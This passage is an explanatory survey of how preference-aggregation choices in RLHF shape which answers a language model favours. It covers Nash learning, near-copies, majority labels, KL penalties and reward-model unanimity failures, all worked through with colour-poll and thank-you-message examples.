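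The proof uses a game with k + 1 players, who each write one answer using the same policy. A player scores if the user strictly prefers her answer to all the others. At most one player can score, and all have the same chance, so each scores with probability at most 1/(k + 1). At an equilibrium, no player could score more often by switching to another answer. Any rival therefore beats all k answers drawn from the equilibrium policy with probability at most 1/(k + 1).

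No method can guarantee more, because if every ranking of a very long list is equally common, one user in k + 1 prefers a given rival to all k of the different answers offered.

Drawing repeatedly from the Nash learning policy doesn't achieve this guarantee. In the example, the policy always writes the formal message, so ten draws produce ten formal messages, and 49 people would still prefer a casual one. Cai and Zheng's proof uses the same kind of case, with two answers and a majority of ½ + ε. Since ε can be arbitrarily small, extra draws can't guarantee noticeably more than half.

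For k = 2, a model at an equilibrium of the new game writes the formal message 42 per cent of the time, the compromise 17 per cent and the casual message 41 per cent. On average, two draws include a message at least as good as the rival for 83 per cent of people, whichever message the rival is, and 66 per cent get their first choice. The two draws are identical 37 per cent of the time, whereas a model that always wrote one formal and one casual message would give everyone their favourite. Cai and Zheng use independent draws because developers rarely train models to write whole sets of answers, and the number of possible sets grows exponentially with k.

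*Proportionality in Ranking Compression* (2026), a paper on representing many people's rankings with a few, also gives reason to expect that cases like this one are easier than most. It shows that one form of proportionality, which no method can guarantee in general, is possible when the options lie along a line and everyone prefers those closer to their own favourite. The three messages fit this description, and two rankings represent all hundred people exactly.

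Users may not want to read several answers, and a program that chooses for them will sometimes choose wrongly. If the developer trains a policy for k answers but shows only one, the guarantee falls to 1/(k + 1). For k = 2, that is a third, compared with a half under Nash learning. Cai and Zheng haven't yet tested the method on language models.

### The case for the majority

One argument for majority rule is that it gives more people their first choice. If the model always writes formally, 51 people in a hundred get their favourite. Under random dictatorship, the average is 50.02, so the difference is small. With a 75 to 25 split, however, majority rule gives 75 people their favourite, while random dictatorship gives it to an average of 62.5. Another argument is that, with the 51 to 49 split, random dictatorship gives the people who like formal messages their last choice 49 per cent of the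 time.

Random dictatorship also never selects the compromise, just as it never selected the sixth colour that suited everyone in the earlier example. If all hundred people place the compromise more than 51 per cent of the way from their worst answer to their best, they would all rather get it every time than enter the lottery. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of proportionality covers only first choices, and they plan to extend it to lower ones.

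A proportional rule also gives weight to answers that most people reject. If five people in a hundred want a sarcastic message to the manager, the model writes one for about one user in twenty under random dictatorship, including users who would be horrified to send it. Kim and colleagues' method can give such answers more weight than their support, because α sets a minimum for each answer but no maximum. Suppose there are one polite message and ten sarcastic ones, the same five people prefer every sarcastic message to the polite one, and people are otherwise evenly split among the ten. The polite message has a u of 0.95 and each sarcastic one has 0.05, so the model is sarcastic 34 per cent of the time.

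The persistent minority still has a complaint, since a margin of two people in a hundred is a weak reason for 49 to lose on every prompt. *Justice After Identity* (2026) also warns that alignment with majority values can seriously burden minorities. But it argues that alignment needs a way to distinguish legitimate pluralism from preventable harm, rather than giving weight to every preference. It is easy to classify a taste for casual messages as legitimate pluralism and a taste for dangerous medical advice as preventable harm. Win rates can be the same in both cases, so a developer has to decide which disagreements deserve a proportional answer before applying any of these rules.

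## Copied answers, majority labels and the reference model

Before a developer applies either rule, someone decides which answers the annotators see, how to record their choices and what kind of reward model to fit. These decisions can change the winner even if nobody's preferences change. In the colour poll of Maura-Rivero and colleagues, red beat blue 7 points to 6 under the Borda count, but blue always won under the equilibrium.

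### Three extra copies of blue

Suppose the language model phrases one answer in four ways ("blue", "Blue", "It's blue" and "I'd say blue") and the developer puts all four on the list. Annotators who compare two of these versions split 50–50. Each version still beats both red and green by 60 to 40.

Red's average win rate is now (4 × 0.4 + 1)/5 = 0.52, and each version of blue's is (0.6 + 0.6 + 3 × 0.5)/5 = 0.54. A reward model fitted to equal numbers of each comparison now scores blue 0.07 above red instead of 0.31 below it. With β = 5 and a reference policy that picks each colour equally often, blue's share of the answers rises from 18 to 58 per cent. The equilibrium still gives blue every time, because each version beats red and green, but the win rates no longer determine which version it gives.

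The copies affect the reward model by changing the comparison distribution. Against green, red's win rate is 0.4 higher than blue's. Against red or blue, blue's win rate is 0.1 higher than red's, if we count a colour's comparison with itself as a tie. Red therefore has the higher Borda score exactly when green makes up more than a fifth of the answers that annotators see. Green's share falls from a third in the original list to a sixth in the longer one, so blue wins. Three extra copies of red would also make blue win, because they would reduce green's share too, while extra copies of green would increase red's lead.

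Someone who wants blue to win can therefore add more wordings of red or blue to the list, without lying about any preference. Usually the extra wordings are unintentional. Halpern and colleagues point out that a model's answers tend to cluster around a few styles and meanings, so the number of versions of an answer reflects the developer's sampling and filtering as much as anyone's preferences. Developers can merge exact copies before training, but paraphrases are harder to catch.

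### Giving crowded answers less weight

In 1987, Nicolaus Tideman introduced the idea that a voting rule should ignore copies of a candidate. Procaccia and colleagues adapt it to rewards and to answers that are only nearly identical. They call a training method robust to approximate clones if a new answer that is close enough to an existing one gets almost the same reward and hardly changes any other reward. They prove that the standard reward model isn't robust in this sense, even when each person values similar answers similarly and the developer knows the true win rates.

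Their remedy gives each answer a a weight w(a), which is the share of the space of possible answers that lies closer to a than to any other answer on the list. Each pair's term in the Bradley-Terry loss is then multiplied by both weights, so the pair a, b contributes

−w(a) · w(b) · [P(a,b) · log σ(r(a) − r(b)) + P(b,a) · log σ(r(b) − r(a))].

The penalty on large rewards uses the same weights. The resulting rewards follow a weighted Borda score, and the researchers prove that these rewards are robust to approximate clones.

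In one of their examples, three answers sit at corners of a square, (0,0), (1,0) and (1,1), with weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. If the developer adds an answer at (0.9,1), it gets a weight of 0.395, and the weight of the answer at (1,1) falls to 0.025. Together the two have 0.42, slightly more than the 0.375 that the answer at (1,1) had alone. The excess disappears as the new answer moves closer to (1,1).

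In the colour poll, if each colour occupies a third of the space, the four versions of blue split blue's third and red wins again. But if green occupied less than a fifth of the space, blue would win with or without the copies. The space is usually a set of embeddings, which are lists of numbers that another model computes from each text. Halpern and colleagues note that the result still depends on the embedding, the measure of distance and the boundaries of the space. The developer no longer has to find duplicates, but has to decide when two answers count as close.

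Procaccia and colleagues tested the method on descriptions of Paris. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o mini to write the descriptions and to simulate three types of annotator who valued food, art and romance differently. On the original data, the standard reward model gave descriptions of romance the highest average reward. After the researchers added near-copies, it gave descriptions of art the highest average reward. The weighted version's average rewards hardly changed. The experiment shows that copies can change which topic wins, but it doesn't measure how often this happens in practice. The researchers say that ordinary answers to the same prompt may be more balanced than theirs, and that the effect depends on the annotators' preferences.

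### Near-copies and the equilibrium

Exact copies of an answer don't affect the maximal lottery, but Halpern and colleagues warn that near-copies can change it, however close they are. Suppose 501 people in a thousand prefer "Blue" to "blue", and the developer adds the capitalised version to the list. The equilibrium then switches entirely from "blue" to "Blue". This is harmless, since the answer is still blue. In general, if the original lottery is the only maximal one, adding sufficiently close copies of an answer hardly changes the total probability of all its versions.

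In a close contest, however, even a small difference between copies can change the equilibrium. In the thank-you message example, 51 people wanted a formal message and 49 a casual one. Suppose a new casual draft has a slightly warmer opening, and everyone prefers it to the old casual draft. If two of the 51 also prefer it to the formal message, it becomes the Condorcet winner, and the equilibrium policy always produces it. A developer who generates twenty casual drafts and one formal draft has twenty chances to get such a casual version. With a small panel, one of the twenty may also win just because of who happened to judge it.

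### Fitting the reward to majority labels

Developers who collect several opinions on each pair often keep only the majority's choice. Halpern and colleagues report that the developers of many prominent systems do this because they treat disagreement as noise. In the colour poll, the data would then record blue as always beating red and green, and red as always beating green.

The Borda result still applies, but to these labels instead of the win rates. An answer's average label is the share of its majority contests that it wins, so the reward model ranks the answers by their number of wins. This is the Copeland rule, which Arthur Copeland proposed in 1951. Blue has two wins, red has one and green has none. A Condorcet winner is the only answer that wins all its contests, so it always gets the highest reward. A single score per answer can therefore be Condorcet-consistent, and a developer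 who wants the majority's favourite doesn't need Nash learning to get it.

Majority labels also remove the influence of the comparison distribution in this case. Blue comes first however often annotators see green, as long as every pair occurs and the labels are correct. With only three annotators per pair, though, the majority label for blue against red is correct 65 per cent of the time.

The minority on each pair loses out, because a label doesn't show how large it was. Without a penalty on large rewards, blue's reward would now grow without limit. With λ = 0.1, the rewards are 1.76 for blue, 0 for red and −1.76 for green. The three thank-you messages get the same three rewards, although people split only 51 to 49 on every pair. With β = 5, the model now writes the formal message more than 99.9 per cent of the time, up from 38 per cent when the rewards reflected how close the votes were.

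The Copeland rule may leave all the options in a majority cycle tied. In the loan example, refusing, lending half and lending all each win one contest, so they get equal rewards and the trained policy is the same as the reference policy, whatever the value of β. If the developer adds a slightly worse copy of the full loan, half a loan and the original full loan each have two wins, while refusing and the copy each have one. Refusing drops from a tie for first to a tie for last.

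### One label for each pair

Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) argue in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* that ordinary preference training often behaves like the Copeland rule without any change to the data. Reward models do well in practice despite failing most of the standard conditions for voting rules, which they explain by the fact that developers usually collect only one judgement per pair, since paying two people to judge it would double the cost.

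They assume that exactly one annotator compares each pair of answers to a prompt, so every recorded win rate is 0 or 1. Different annotators may judge different pairs, and even one annotator's choices may form a cycle. If one answer wins all of its recorded comparisons, the standard reward model ranks it first. If the recorded choices are consistent with a ranking, the model reproduces that ranking.

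Xiao and colleagues call this consistency "largely incidental", because it depends on a limit that developers accept to save money. For data with several judgements per pair, they propose to minimise

−Σ 1[P(a,b) > ½] · log σ(r(a) − r(b)), with the sum over all ordered pairs of answers.

The bracket equals 1 if a majority prefers a to b and 0 otherwise, so this is the usual loss with majority labels. The paper proves that if everyone has a complete ranking, the method ranks a Condorcet winner first when one exists and respects unanimous preferences. The second property holds because if everyone prefers a to b, then a beats b and every answer that b beats, so a has more wins.

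With one judgement per pair, the reward model doesn't always give the chosen answer a higher reward than the rejected one. If an annotator picks a over b, b over c and c over a, all three answers get the same reward, even though the only recorded judgement of a and b favours a. Xiao and colleagues don't consider this a serious failure, because no ranking can satisfy all the choices in a cycle.

A more important limit of their theorem is that the "majority" for each pair is one person. If the developer draws one of the five voters at random for each pair of colours, red wins both of its comparisons 40 per cent of the time, blue wins both of its comparisons 36 per cent of the time, and the labels form a cycle the remaining 24 per cent. The reward model follows the recorded winner, which is red more often than blue, even though most people prefer blue. If one randomly chosen person judges all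 three pairs, the model reproduces her ranking, so blue comes first 60 per cent of the time and red 40. This amounts to random dictatorship, except that the draw happens once, during data collection, and every later user gets the same person's favourite.

A real reward model also learns from many prompts at once. Suppose a developer collected one label per pair on each of a thousand versions of the colour question. If the network treated the versions alike, it would fit the average labels, which would be close to the original win rates, and it would rank red first, as the Borda count does. The theorem is therefore a weak explanation of why preference training works well for a whole population.

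### The pull of the reference policy

The standard results about voting rules apply when nothing limits how far the trained policy can move from the reference policy. Gölz and colleagues treat this as a special case, since developers normally limit or penalise the distance. *Regularization in the Axiomatic Approach to Learning from Human Preferences*, a 2026 conference paper, proves that such a penalty improves the properties of the equilibrium, while the Borda count still fails key conditions. The paper treats this as a reason to prefer practical versions of Nash learning to standard reward training.

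One benefit of the KL penalty is that it makes the equilibrium respond smoothly to small changes in preferences. Suppose the penalty has a weight τ of 0.1 and the reference policy writes "Blue" and "blue" equally often. If 501 people in a thousand prefer the capital letter, the capital appears in slightly over half of the equilibrium's blue answers instead of all of them. In the loan example without the penalty, two people's change of mind cut the full loan's probability from 32 per cent to zero. With τ = 0.1 and a reference policy that gives each answer equally often, the probability falls only from about 20 to 18 per cent.

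The drawback is that the policy no longer always gives the Condorcet winner. The table shows the equilibrium for the colour poll when the reference policy picks each colour equally often.

| Weight τ on the KL penalty | Red | Blue | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 31% | 64% | 5% |
| 0.43 | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| 1 | 37% | 36% | 27% |

When the penalty's weight is above about 0.43, the policy produces red more often than blue, although three of the five people prefer blue. This happens for the same reason that the copies have an effect. Red does better than blue on average when more than a fifth of the opponents are green, and a strong penalty keeps the policy producing that much green. A strong penalty can therefore make the equilibrium favour the same answer as the Borda count.

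*Aggregation Rules Induced by KL-Regularised Preference Dynamics on Networks* shows how far the penalised equilibrium can be from unbeaten.

 This 2026 paper proves that no challenger can win more than half of its comparisons with the equilibrium by a margin larger than

τ · log(1/m), where m is the smallest probability that the reference policy gives to any answer.

Against the equilibrium policy, no policy has a better win rate after the penalty than the equilibrium policy itself. A challenger can win more than half the time only if its penalty is higher, and its penalty is at most the amount in the formula. For three equally likely colours and τ = 0.1, the limit is 0.11, so no challenger wins more than 61 per cent of the time. The bound is of little use for long answers. If the reference policy writes some letter with probability one in 10²⁰, the formula gives 4.6, which rules nothing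 out because win rates never exceed 1.

The penalty doesn't correct the Borda count's result in the colour poll. Halpern and colleagues show that an answer with a higher Borda score always gains more, relative to its probability under the reference policy, than one with a lower score. Red therefore gains more than blue at every strength of penalty. Limiting distance from the reference policy can also make the Borda count lose much more average benefit than the equilibrium. *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (2026) attributes this to comparisons with answers that the reference policy rarely produces.

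Under both targets, the developer chooses the reference policy and the strength of the penalty, and these choices favour people who like what the model already writes. If red made up 80 per cent of the reference policy's answers, and blue and green 10 per cent each, red would make up about 75 per cent of the equilibrium's answers at τ = 0.1, even though the majority for blue would be unchanged.

### When the reward contradicts everyone

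If everyone prefers one answer to another, an unrestricted reward model always gives the preferred answer the higher reward, because that answer has the higher Borda score. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) proves that this can fail when the reward has to be a weighted sum of fixed features, as it is when developers train only the last layer of a network.

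*Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) gives an example with one person and three answers. The version below uses invented numbers and feature names. The person values an answer at half its score for detail plus its full score for warmth. The reward model's weights on detail and warmth can be any two numbers whose squares add up to 1.

| Answer | Detail | Warmth | Value to the person | Fitted reward |
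|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | −0.1 | 0.1 | 0.05 | −0.09 |

This example has only one person, so there is no disagreement. That person prefers C to B, but the best fit gives detail a weight of 0.998 and warmth a weight of 0.055, so the reward model ranks B above C. Two of the three comparisons involve A, which differs from the others mainly in detail. Putting almost all the weight on detail makes the model very confident about those two comparisons and only slightly wrong about the third. The total loss is 1.34, whereas the person's own weights, scaled to the permitted size, would get every comparison right but have a loss of 1.68.

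Without the limit on the weights, larger weights would solve the problem. Hollender and Kraiczy explain that disagreement between people works like such a limit, because a large gap in reward adds a lot to the loss whenever some people prefer the answer with the lower reward. The original counterexample of Ge and colleagues has two groups who disagree about almost everything. They agree on how one answer compares with its near-copy, but that comparison affects the total loss so little that the fitted reward model can rank the two in the wrong order.

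Unanimity can still fail with more flexible reward models. Hollender and Kraiczy prove this for polynomials of any fixed degree and for small neural networks with one hidden layer and bounded parameters. Majority labels don't solve the problem either. Xiao and colleagues report that when rewards are weighted sums of features, the Copeland loss can violate unanimity, although it still matches the majority ranking when one exists. Ge and colleagues designed a different method, based on the Copeland rule, that satisfies unanimity.

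Hollender and Kraiczy would rather change the data. They prove that a reward model that is a weighted sum of features respects unanimity if the differences between compared answers point equally often in every direction and are all the same size, under some further assumptions. Even then, the model can go against majority preferences. Real data are unlikely to be so even, so the reward model will tend to favour people who care about the features on which the compared answers differ most. The developer influences this by choosing both the model and the comparisons.

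Large groups of people rarely agree completely, but Hollender and Kraiczy consider a case where complete agreement is more realistic. Some developers judge answers by a short list of written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, and each principle can be treated as a voter. A reward model that violates unanimity can then give a higher reward to an answer that is both less helpful and more harmful than another.

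### Answers that the model can't tell apart

A reward model has to give the same reward to two answers with the same features. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, conclude that the features determine which answers count as separate options. In the colour poll, a model that has the same features for blue and green gives red a reward 0.85 higher than either. With the same five people making the same choices, a model that has the same features for red and green gives blue a reward 0.41 higher than either.

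Richer features don't always improve the fit. Dong and colleagues divide the avoidable loss into two parts. One comes from preferences the model can't represent because it treats different answers as the same. The other comes from preferences it can represent but no single reward can fit, such as those in a majority cycle. Richer features reduce the first part but can increase the second by revealing more cycles. In experiments on artificial data and on three real collections of preferences, the total was often lowest with an intermediate number of features.

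Developers also decide whether to treat prompts separately. *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) compares ten language models on 8,742 prompts, using the preferences of three judges. It scores each method by the advantage the best opponent could gain over that method's choice of models, so lower scores are better. A single maximal lottery for all prompts scored 0.423. A Borda-like method that took the prompt into account scored 0.395, and an equilibrium that did so scored 0.380. The Borda-like method beat the single lottery even though this measure favours equilibria by design. In this test, treating prompts separately made more difference than replacing the Borda count with an equilibrium.
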